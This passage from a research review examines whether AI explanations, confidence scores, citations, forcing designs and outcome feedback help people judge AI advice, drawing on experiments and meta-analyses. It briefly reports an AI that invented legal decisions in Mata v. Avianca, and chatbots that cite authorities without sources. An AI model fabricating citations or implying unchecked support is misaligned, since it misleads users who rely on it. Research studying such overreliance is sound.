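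Everyone who received advice saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, so the experiment tested what an explanation adds to a confidence score. For the reviews, a method called LIME estimated which words had mattered most to the AI's answer, and the screen highlighted them. No program could write reasonable explanations for the LSAT questions, so the researchers adapted them from a preparation book. The book explained only the correct options, so the researchers wrote a supporting argument for each wrong one in the same style.

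The results for beer reviews were:

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People with the AI's answer and confidence | 89% |
| People who also saw an explanation of that answer | 88% |

The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant. On all three tasks, people with AI advice did better than people alone or the AI alone. But no kind of explanation made them significantly more accurate than the confidence score did.

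On beer reviews and LSAT questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out in these averages.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged one, people who saw the explanation did 5% better than those who saw only the confidence score. Bansal and colleagues note that most people could judge these reviews correctly on their own. Participants learned the right answer after each review, so they may have noticed the AI's mistakes and stopped relying on it. In a sample of written comments, 30% of those who judged book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for LSAT questions.

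That could explain why the explanations did no harm, but not why they helped, since people without explanations saw the same mistakes. Perhaps the highlights made obvious errors even easier to notice, as hoped. But the AI was wrong on only eight of the book reviews, so one or two unusual reviews could have produced the exception.

Few people seem to have used explanations to check the AI's reasoning, as researchers had hoped. Only 17 of the comments from people who saw explanations (about 5%) mentioned doing this, and another 29 mentioned using them to read faster.

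### Why adaptive explanations did not raise accuracy

Bansal and colleagues had also tried to fix the problem. In a pilot with beer reviews, highlighting evidence for only the AI's answer seemed to work better when the AI was right, and highlighting evidence for both answers seemed to work better when it was wrong. They therefore designed adaptive explanations, which highlighted only words that supported the AI's answer if its confidence was above about 89%, and words that supported either answer if it was not.

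With adaptive explanations, people agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, as intended, but they were not significantly more accurate on any task than with the confidence score alone. Accuracy did not differ significantly whether a researcher or a program picked the highlights, although participants preferred the researcher's. On beer reviews, 53% found the researcher's highlights useful, compared with 38% for the program's.

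Bansal and colleagues suggest two reasons. When the AI was confident, people had to agree with it more but still catch its rare mistakes. There was also almost nothing to gain, because the AI made only one such mistake among the 25 high-confidence reviews of each kind.

To improve on the AI's answers when it was unsure, people had to disagree with it more often and also find the right answer themselves. But the AI was still right on 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews, so someone who simply disagreed more often would reject more right answers than wrong ones. People had to work out which seven were wrong, and highlighting evidence on both sides didn't show them which side was stronger.

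### An experiment in which explanations changed little

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues tested explanations that used rules instead of highlights in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020). They asked 300 people to predict either incomes or whether defendants would reoffend. The AI was right about 84% of the time on incomes and 69% on reoffending. For each task, 50 people had no AI, 50 saw its prediction, and 50 saw both the prediction and a rule listing facts that were enough to determine it.

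Seeing the AI's prediction made people more accurate on incomes but not on reoffending. Adding the rule made no significant difference to accuracy on either task, and it didn't make people follow the AI more often. This experiment is therefore a partial exception to the pattern of explanations raising acceptance. A bare rule may be less persuasive than a paragraph of reasons. The experiment could also have missed a rise of a few percentage points, because the researchers chose the number of participants to detect medium-sized effects.

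In the income task, people who saw both the AI's prediction and the rule explaining it did much better than people without an AI, but most of the improvement came from the prediction. If the researchers had compared only these two groups, they might have credited the improvement to the explanation.

### Explanations written by language models

Some of the same researchers later tested written arguments in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026). They asked 320 people to predict incomes or whether students would pass a class. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, also made these predictions and explained them in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

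None of these explanations significantly changed accuracy. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with no explanation, and much of the increase appeared to come from following wrong predictions. The last finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is less certain than the rest.

Kim and colleagues asked 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI answered half of them correctly. The researchers generated its explanations by asking ChatGPT why each answer was correct, even when it was wrong. People who saw an explanation accepted more answers and were far less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When the answer was wrong and came without sources, 28% of them wanted to ask one, compared with 65% of people who saw no explanation.

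Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked five groups of 25 people to judge whether an AI's answers were correct. The problems came from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and most participants could not solve them. Some participants saw an argument for the answer, and others saw the reasoning trace, the text some models produce before they answer.

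*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also tested written explanations, with 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. The table compares the three experiments and, for Kim and colleagues' experiment, includes only the answers without sources.

| Experiment | Explanation | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | None | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| | Argument for the answer | 78.2% | 82.8% |
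| Palod and colleagues | None | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| | Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| | Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | None | 69.9% | 60.0% |
| | Written explanation | 74.6% | 62.3% |

Arguments and written explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers in all three experiments. Acceptance of right answers rose more, so people may have become slightly better at telling the two apart. But none of the experiments established this, and Marusich and colleagues' exploratory analysis suggested the opposite.

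Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces make people more likely to accept an AI's answer without helping them judge whether it is right. Their figures don't clearly support this, since people who saw traces accepted more right answers than people who didn't, and about the same number of wrong ones. The paper also doesn't report significance tests for these differences, some of which amount to only a few judgements.

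People did not reliably recognize which explanations described the AI's reasoning. They rated the arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the traces, even though a different model wrote the arguments after the AI had answered.

Kim and colleagues did find some evidence that explanations can help people reject wrong answers. Three of their 12 explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, more than two thirds of South Americans were said to live in Brazil, but the populations given were 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also reports that some participants judged how reliable the AI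 was by the logical fallacies in its explanations.

But people accepted about 73% of wrong answers that came with no explanation, so a plain contradiction did little more than cancel the persuasive effect of an explanation. Only three questions had contradictions, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

These experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025. Marusich and colleagues ran their prompts on newer models and expect similar results, but they did not test the new explanations on people.

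### Why explanations persuade

People may accept wrong advice because they skim the explanation, because they take its presence as a sign that the AI is competent, or because it gives reasons for only one answer. These causes can act together, and few experiments were designed to separate them.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found clear signs that people skim AI explanations. They asked 283 people to predict which university students would drop out, and in one of the AI's explanations they hid an instruction to choose a particular answer. Of the participants shown that explanation, 87% missed the instruction. But in that case the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, so they had little reason to read on. People spent about twice as long on the advice when the AI disagreed with them.

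Skimming is probably not the whole cause. Marusich and colleagues displayed their explanations word by word and let people answer only after the full text had appeared, but people still followed the AI more often, though some may have waited without reading. But in Spillner and colleagues' experiment, people spent longest on written explanations, and these were very persuasive for participants with no experience of AI. When the AI disagreed with them, those participants switched to its answer 77% of the time if it was right and 73% if it was wrong.

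An explanation may also persuade people simply by being there. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes research by the psychologist Ellen Langer, who found that people may be satisfied by an empty reason even though they notice when a reason is missing. When Lai and Tan highlighted random words in the hotel reviews, people followed the AI 73.4% of the time, significantly more often than when they saw only its verdict. Random highlights contain no argument, so this is the clearest evidence that having an explanation affects people regardless of what it says. The content mattered too, since people followed the AI 78.7% of the time with real highlights.

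Almost any added detail may make people more likely to accept an AI's advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. Lai and Tan found that people followed the AI more often even when the screen showed its accuracy as only 50%. The effect disappeared when the screen also showed that this meant 5 correct answers out of 10.

Results are less consistent when trust is measured by questionnaire. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), explanations raised trust whether they were pictures, rules or text. But *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that explanations never raised trust, and that poor ones lowered it for a moderately accurate classifier.

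An explanation's content may persuade people because it usually supports whatever answer the AI gave. The LSAT participants read a carefully written argument for the AI's answer even when that answer was wrong, and so did most of Kim and colleagues' participants who saw explanations of wrong answers. Stronger language doesn't seem necessary. Marusich and colleagues found that people followed the AI no more often with extremely persuasive explanations than with neutral ones, perhaps because the exaggeration put them off.

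Palod and colleagues tested the effect of one-sided explanations more directly by giving another group arguments both for and against each answer. This group accepted 46.9% of wrong answers, compared with 58.0% among people who saw only arguments in favour. They also accepted fewer right answers, 67.7% compared with 74.0%. These results fit the idea that one-sided explanations cause overreliance, but the groups were small. An argument against every answer may also act as a general warning, much like hedges placed at random. To separate these effects, researchers could compare two-sided explanations with one-sided explanations plus a warning.

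People may not use evidence against an answer even when they are shown it. In the used-car experiment, the AI combined one assessment based on photographs with another based on the car's specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. When the assessments agreed, showing people both raised acceptance of right answers from 71% to 80% and of wrong answers from 62.5% to 75%. When they disagreed, showing both made almost no difference to acceptance.

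## Explanations that help people check the advice

Highlighted words and written arguments can show why an AI chose its answer, but the person making the decision needs to know whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations help a person and an AI outperform either one alone only to the extent that they let the person verify the answer. An explanation also saves effort only if checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone.

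### A maze path and a highlighted review

Suppose a person asks an AI whether a large maze has a way out, and the answer is yes. Without an explanation, she has to trust the answer or search the maze herself, which might take several minutes. If the AI also highlights a path, she can follow it in seconds to see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems, a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are quick to check but may take an extremely long time to find.

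Now suppose an AI wrongly labels a film review as positive and highlights a sentence that praises the special effects. That sentence is positive, so the highlight doesn't reveal the mistake. The reviewer later calls the film terrible, but the reader has to read the rest of the review to find that out, just as she would have without the AI.

Highlighting works better for some other questions. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born and the AI highlights "Ulm" in a trusted encyclopedia, she can confirm the answer without reading the whole article.

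A highlight can sometimes expose a mistake, but Fok and Weld argue that this seldom improves decisions. An AI often makes mistakes for believable reasons, as with the film review. It can also reach the right answer for a bad reason, so a person who rejects an answer because of its bad reason may be rejecting good advice. Even if she is right to reject it, she still has to solve the problem herself.

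Some explanations allow only a partial check. A path that crosses a wall proves that the AI's route is wrong, but there may still be another way out. To check which of three exits is nearest, a person would need to see the shortest path to each, because a path to one of them proves little. For some questions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, no explanation can settle the answer in time, because it depends partly on events that haven't happened yet.

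An explanation can help people check an AI's answer even if it doesn't describe how the AI reached it. For example, a path through a maze is just as easy to check if a second program drew it afterwards. A list of all the numbers inside a model may describe its workings exactly but be useless to a doctor with a patient waiting.

If people can reliably recognise right answers, even a poor AI can help them. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time. A person who is right 80% of the time alone accepts its right answers and ignores the rest. If the AI is as likely to be right on images she finds hard as on those she finds easy, she will be right in 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82% of cases. She gains two percentage points, but must check nine wrong suggestions for every right one.

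As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 decision tasks from earlier experiments. In all five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people using the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it also happened without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, and the studies' results were already public. A stronger test would deliberately vary how easy the advice is to check and observe what people do.

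### What a check is worth

People may not check an answer even when they can. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat overreliance as the result of a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of a right answer.

Suppose an AI is wrong in 20% of cases, and each error that slips through costs 10, in money or any other unit. A check that always catches errors saves 0.20 × 10 = 2 per case on average. It is worth making if it costs 1 but not if it costs 3. If the AI is wrong in only 5% of cases, the check saves 0.5 per case and isn't worth making at either price. In general,

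value of a check = error rate × share of errors caught × cost of an error

This assumes that a person who catches an error can correct it without further effort. In a maze, she would still have to find the right exit, which makes the check less useful.

An explanation that reduces the effort of checking from 3 to 1 should therefore change people's behaviour when the error rate is 20%, but not when it is 5%. As an AI improves, its users have less reason to check its advice, and a larger share of its remaining errors will get through. A confidence score could help. Suppose all the errors of the AI with the 5% error rate fall in the quarter of cases where its confidence score is low. It is then wrong in 20% of those cases, so a check that takes an effort of 1 is worthwhile only there.

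Checking advice may also take one person's time but mainly benefit someone else. For example, a mistake harms the patient more than the doctor, so the doctor may check less than the patient would want.

### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account in five online experiments with 731 people in total. Participants had to find the real exit from a maze with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had scored alone in pilot tests. When it was wrong, the path to its suggested exit went through a wall. Participants practised with feedback but got none during the main task.

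In the first experiment, 340 people saw either the AI's answer alone or the answer with a highlighted path. Half of them solved easy and medium mazes (10 × 10 and 25 × 25 squares), and the other half solved hard ones (50 × 50). The second experiment added 170 people who read the path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". In the fourth experiment, 114 people solved hard mazes, earning one cent per right answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.

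The table compares how often people followed the AI's wrong answers. A positive figure means they followed them more often in the first condition named.

| Comparison | Mazes | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone and highlighted path | Easy | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Answer alone and highlighted path | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| Answer alone and highlighted path | Hard | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
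| Written directions and highlighted path | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| Written directions and highlighted path | Hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| One-cent and 50-cent bonus | Hard | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

The figures appear to be differences in log odds. If so, the odds of following a wrong answer in a hard maze were about 5.7 times as high without the highlighted path as with it. In easy mazes the path made no clear difference, presumably because people could find the exit almost as quickly as they could check the AI's path. In an exploratory analysis, the path also made people more accurate in hard mazes.

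Written directions contained the same information as the highlighted path, but people had to trace each step themselves. In an exploratory comparison, people followed wrong answers about as often with the directions as with no explanation. The larger bonus also reduced overreliance, as expected if people weigh effort against reward.

The third experiment tested a display meant to make errors obvious. If the AI's path crossed a wall, the rest of the path turned blue. None of the 15 people who saw this display followed a wrong answer. But a program that can detect the crossing could also discard the answer, so a real system would have little use for this display.

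In the last experiment, 76 people could solve a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits, or accept fewer credits to see an explanation as well. The program adjusted the offer after each choice to find how many credits they would give up for the explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones. They also gave up about 19 more for a highlighted path, the kind of explanation that had reduced overreliance most, than for written directions.

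These results are good evidence that the effort of checking matters, but the explanations were unusually good. Every wrong answer came with a path that visibly broke the rules. An AI that misjudges a film review can still highlight sensible words.

The researchers had first tried a reading task in which the AI highlighted its answer in one or five paragraphs from Wikipedia. They stopped early because there seemed to be no large effect. Many participants wrote that they had skimmed the text, so a highlight may have saved them little work. That fits the theory, although the researchers offered this explanation only after seeing the results. It also suggests that highlighting an answer, though enough to confirm Einstein's birthplace, helps mainly when the text takes a long time to search.

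### Making people think before they accept advice

Even a quick check helps only if people do it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that push people to think about a decision before they accept an AI's suggestion. They call these designs cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, where a checklist or a deliberate pause can make a doctor reconsider a hasty diagnosis.

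In the experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and four possible replacements, with estimates of how much each would reduce the carbohydrate and how similar it would taste.

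In two ordinary designs, the suggestion and explanation appeared at once, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing designs worked differently:

- People had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion.
- They had to click a button to see it.
- They had to give their own answer first and could then change it.

The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to remove.

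| Result | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance, from 64% to 48%, but did not make people more accurate overall. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that when it was right, people were right about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and 67% with the forcing designs. With the forcing designs, people seem to have rejected more bad advice but also more good advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly.

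When the AI was wrong, people with the forcing designs still did much worse than people without an AI. Yet these errors should have been fairly easy to notice by comparing the AI's list of ingredients with the photograph, because the list left out the main source of carbohydrate.

People rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex than the ordinary ones. They also trusted them slightly less (3.72 compared with 3.91 on a five-point scale) and wanted to use them often slightly less (3.62 compared with 3.78 on the same scale), but these differences were not significant. People who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

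Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by "need for cognition", a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. High scorers followed wrong suggestions 57% of the time with the forcing designs and 77% without them. Low scorers did so 37% and 50% of the time, a difference that was not significant. The researchers warn that such designs could widen the gap between the groups, since high scorers already did better at the task.

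The evidence for this is mixed. A fall that was significant in one group but not in the other does not show that the falls differed in size. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who identified the right ingredient rose by similar amounts in both groups, from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers. The high scorers were also the ones who disliked the forcing designs, rating them significantly lower for both trust and preference.

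### Evidence without a recommendation

If the AI makes no recommendation, people can't accept one without thinking. The researcher Tim Miller proposed such a design, called evaluative AI, in 2023. A medical system, for example, would list the most likely diseases instead of naming one, and let the doctor call up evidence for and against each.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested part of this idea with 375 people in Germany. Participants read 20 facts about each of four people and estimated the probability that the person earned more than the median income. The AI was a simple statistical model whose Shapley values served as the evidence, presented in bar charts and sentences. In the evaluative group, participants had to click to see the evidence on each side.

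Participants could earn up to £6 for accurate estimates, as measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which is 1 if the income was above the median and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| What people saw | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
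| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The evaluative group had the worst average score, but the groups did not differ significantly. Each person made only four estimates, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit or harm. Every group that saw evidence took significantly longer than the groups that had no AI or only a recommendation. Only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative group opened the evidence every time.

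The explanations may have brought no benefit because people couldn't use them to check the advice. Shapley values don't show whether an estimate is right, even when they are sorted into evidence for and against.

Kornowicz also describes a contrary result from 2024. Le and colleagues hid the recommendation, showed evidence for several options, and found that people judged house prices better without taking longer. Their task had six facts per house instead of 20, and some evidence was visible from the start. Either difference might have made the evidence easier to use.

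### Comparing the case with examples

A doctor can check a suggested diagnosis by comparing the patient's image with confirmed cases of the same disease. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, built a display for this that shows the AI's diagnosis of a chest X-ray beside four other X-rays in which physicians have confirmed that condition.

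The study included 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each diagnosed 12 X-rays, three with each kind of help. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right on two thirds of them. One version of the display highlighted the region that most influenced the AI.

| Help | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 24% |
| AI's diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
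| Diagnosis and highlighted region | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and comparison images | 69% | 27% |

When the AI was right, physicians did best with comparison images, but only five percentage points better than with the diagnosis alone, and the 95% intervals overlap heavily (57% to 81% and 51% to 76%). The images seemed to help most when physicians felt unsure. In those cases, they were right about 30% of the time with comparison images and 15% with the diagnosis alone, though these figures come from even fewer answers.

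Physicians didn't catch more of the AI's mistakes when they had the comparison images, as they should have if they had used the images to verify the diagnosis. An AI may tend to confuse diseases that look alike, so confirmed examples of the wrong disease would also resemble the patient's X-ray. Overall, physicians with comparison images were right about 55% of the time, compared with 67% for the AI alone.

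Similar images also did not improve accuracy in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, where 274 people identified birds in 12 photographs. The AI was right on seven. Participants' final accuracy was 66.9% with the AI's answer alone, 65.5% with highlighted features, 65.4% with two photographs that the AI treated as similar, and 63.4% with both kinds of explanation.

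Everyone in this experiment could consult a reference photograph of each species, so even people without an explanation could check the AI's answer. That may be why they did so well. When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 89% of the time on average, compared with 79% for people shown similar photographs and 73% for people shown both kinds of explanation. The similar photographs had no species names, so they showed which birds the AI had rated as similar but not whether its answer was right.

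A second task supports this reading. Participants used the AI's explanations to predict its answers for four new birds. When the AI was wrong and the explanation was good, people who saw similar photographs were 34 percentage points better at predicting its answers than people who saw only highlights. They could work out what the AI would answer, but this had not helped them reject its wrong answers in the first task.

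### Sources and citations

A chatbot can make an answer easier to check by linking to a source. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues also tested this in their experiment with difficult yes-or-no questions. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the answers came with sources or when an explanation contradicted itself, both of which gave them something to check.

However, a link can persuade people who never open it. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, cite earlier research in which citations raised trust even when they only weakly supported the answer. They also mention *Mata v. Avianca*, an American case in which the court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted legal decisions invented by an AI. The lawyers could have discovered the problem by looking up the decisions.

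Chatbots also often mention an authority without linking to a source. A phrase like "according to the agency's official notice" makes an answer sound well supported, but leaves the user to find the notice. To see how common this is, Biswas and Lin analysed 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. The conversations came from a collection of chats that users had shared publicly and another of chats they had agreed to contribute to research.

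In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was responding to an answer that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. Of those answers, 31.9% mentioned research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. In a small sample, only about two thirds of the mentions found by the search program were genuine. At that rate, there would still be roughly 16 answers with a genuine mention for every answer with a web address. The collections had also lost some sources. For Perplexity, an AI search engine, about 40% of the answers with citation-like wording had no link or source left in the records.

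### How people question chatbots

Biswas and Lin used a language model to identify replies in which users checked the answer, by asking for evidence or confirmation (such as "What is your source?"), or challenged it, by disputing it or offering a correction. Users did one or the other in 28.7% of the pairs. In a sample, a human reviewer agreed with 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging labels.

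Much of the questioning occurred in a minority of conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned about 71% or more of the answers. These conversations were more common when people wanted technical help or information than when they wanted help with writing.

Users questioned answers slightly more often when the answers expressed uncertainty. When the researchers adjusted for topic, length and model, the ratio of checking to accepting was 1.10 times as high after these answers as after others, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.04 times as high. In a less detailed analysis, the corresponding figures for answers with a web address were 1.73 and 1.86. Links may give people something specific to question, or chatbots may provide them mostly on subjects where users are already doubtful. Observing conversations can't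 show which explanation is correct.

The records also don't show whether a user opened a link or searched elsewhere, so someone who checked an answer, found it correct and moved on looks the same as someone who never checked. Typing "Are you sure?" does count as checking, although the user is asking the same system that might have made the mistake.

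## Pooled results across studies, and the effect of feedback

Many experiments on AI advice are too small to detect a gain or loss of a few percentage points. A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into a more precise average. Because tasks are scored differently, researchers first convert each result to a standardised effect size (*g*). This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a team that scores 2 points more than its comparison has an effect size of 0.2. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

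### Teams compared with their better partner

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report how well people, the AI, and the two together performed. On average, teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone in each experiment (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

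The researchers then looked for features of the experiments that were associated with better or worse results. The table gives some of the averages from Vaccaro and colleagues' supplement.

| Experiments | Team compared with the better partner | Team compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 | 0.74 |
| People stronger alone | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| AI's explanation shown | −0.25 | 0.62 |
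| No explanation | −0.21 | 0.65 |
| AI's confidence shown | −0.12 | 0.59 |
| No confidence shown | −0.29 | 0.66 |

Neither explanations nor confidence made a significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to study them less and study the kind of task and how work is divided more. Teams showed a performance loss on tasks where they chose between options (−0.27) and an apparent gain on tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image (0.19). The gain is based on only 34 effect sizes and does not differ significantly from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is significant.

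The results depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was stronger, partly because each team was compared with its stronger member. When the AI was stronger, the team had to beat the AI, which was harder than beating the person if the person couldn't tell which of the AI's answers were wrong. But people gained more from AI advice when the AI was stronger, as the right-hand column shows.

### Hotel reviews and bird photographs

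Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an experiment from Cabrera, Perer and Hong's *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023). Participants either judged whether hotel reviews were fake or identified birds in photographs, with advice from a simulated AI that was equally accurate on both tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
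| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust their own judgement. People who can barely tell a fake review from a genuine one have little basis for overruling the AI.

This explanation is plausible, but the team figures appear to come from participants who also saw warnings about the AI's weak spots. For example, the AI often confused two kinds of woodpecker, and participants saw a warning about this when one of these birds came up. People who saw the AI's answer without the warning did worse on the woodpeckers than people with no AI, so their skill with birds was not enough to protect them from bad advice.

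Warnings did not help in the same way with hotel reviews. The AI was right about only 20% of reviews with more than three exclamation marks, and a message gave its accuracy for these reviews. Anyone who believed the message could have reversed the AI's verdict and been right 80% of the time, but accuracy on these reviews did not differ significantly between the groups.

Cabrera and colleagues also tested satellite images, which people classified correctly about 90% of the time on their own. AI advice made no significant difference to their accuracy, so advice does not necessarily improve results when the person is the stronger partner. However, each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

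### What explanations add to the advice

Vaccaro's review is a weak test of explanations, because the experiments that showed them may have differed from the others in many ways. A better test compares people within one experiment who received AI advice with and without an explanation. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled such comparisons from 27 articles, with 7,706 participants in total. All the tasks involved sorting cases into categories.

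Adding explanations to AI advice improved accuracy by an average of 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that is less than one percentage point. Explained advice improved accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, so most of the benefit probably came from the advice itself.

Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag used a standard checklist to rate each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment, participants excluded afterwards, and the lack of a published analysis plan.

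| Risk of bias | Studies in the review | Effect of adding an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17 | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 12 | 0.11 |
| High | 4 | 0.28 |

The effect in the low-risk studies was not significantly different from zero. Leaving out the high-risk studies reduced the overall average to 0.07, which was no longer significant. There were only four high-risk studies, but the effect differed significantly between the three risk levels, which suggests that flaws in the studies made explanations look more useful than they are.

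The kind of explanation made no significant difference. The averages were 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Haag argues that an explanation has to suit the task. A counterfactual might help someone find out how to qualify for a loan, but do little for someone who has to sort cases quickly. The kind may also have made little difference because none of the three usually lets a person verify the answer. Haag did not review the written arguments that chatbots give, so the result may not apply to them.

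### How feedback could make explanations useful

Perhaps explanations help only people who have had a chance to learn from them. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) checked which experiments in the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's review gave outcome feedback, meaning that participants learned the correct answer after each case. Only ten of the papers included any. In a typical study, people judged about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback.

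The researchers estimated how teams did against their better partner, with and without feedback:

| Experiments | Effect sizes | Average (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| With explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| With explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

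Explanations without feedback were associated with clear losses. For explanations with feedback, the estimate was positive, but its interval includes zero and it is based on only 24 effect sizes. In experiments without explanations, there was no good evidence that feedback mattered.

Explanations combined with feedback could help users learn when an AI is likely to be wrong. Suppose an AI predicts people's incomes and shows which facts influenced each prediction. At first, a user can't tell which explanations to believe, since most of them look sensible. If she learns the true income each time, she may notice that predictions based mainly on occupation are usually right, while those based mainly on age are often wrong. She can then be more cautious about new predictions based mainly on age. With feedback alone, she would learn how often the AI is right, but she might not discover what its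 mistakes have in common.

However, this takes many cases. An AI that is wrong 20% of the time makes about six mistakes in 30 cases. If its explanations fall into three types, the user sees about two mistakes with each type, which is hardly enough to tell a pattern from bad luck.

Berger and colleagues stress that their evidence is correlational. None of the 74 papers included an experiment that randomly assigned some participants to get feedback and others to get none, so the experiments with feedback may have had better results for some other reason. According to their list of studies, the 24 effect sizes come from only four papers. One is by Bansal and colleagues, whose human-AI teams outperformed both the person and the AI working alone, and did just as well with only a confidence score as with explanations. A positive average for experiments with explanations and feedback therefore doesn't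 show that the explanations helped.

The researchers tried to rule out other causes by repeating the analysis 12 times, each time allowing for one of the features that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded. The direction of the results stayed the same, but this can't rule out the effect of several features acting together, or of a feature that nobody recorded. Feedback may also simply make people better at the task, as practice seems to have done in Ma and colleagues' income experiments.

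### An experiment that varied feedback

In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) ran the kind of test that the 74 papers lacked. In two online experiments, 1,511 people read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event, and estimated how likely each couple was to want a second date. Participants first judged 12 couples without help, two of them for practice. They then saw an AI's estimates for the same couples and could revise their own.

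The researchers randomly assigned people to see no explanation, a chart of what influenced the AI's estimates overall, or a local explanation of each estimate. Some people in each group also learned what the couple had decided after revising each of their own estimates.

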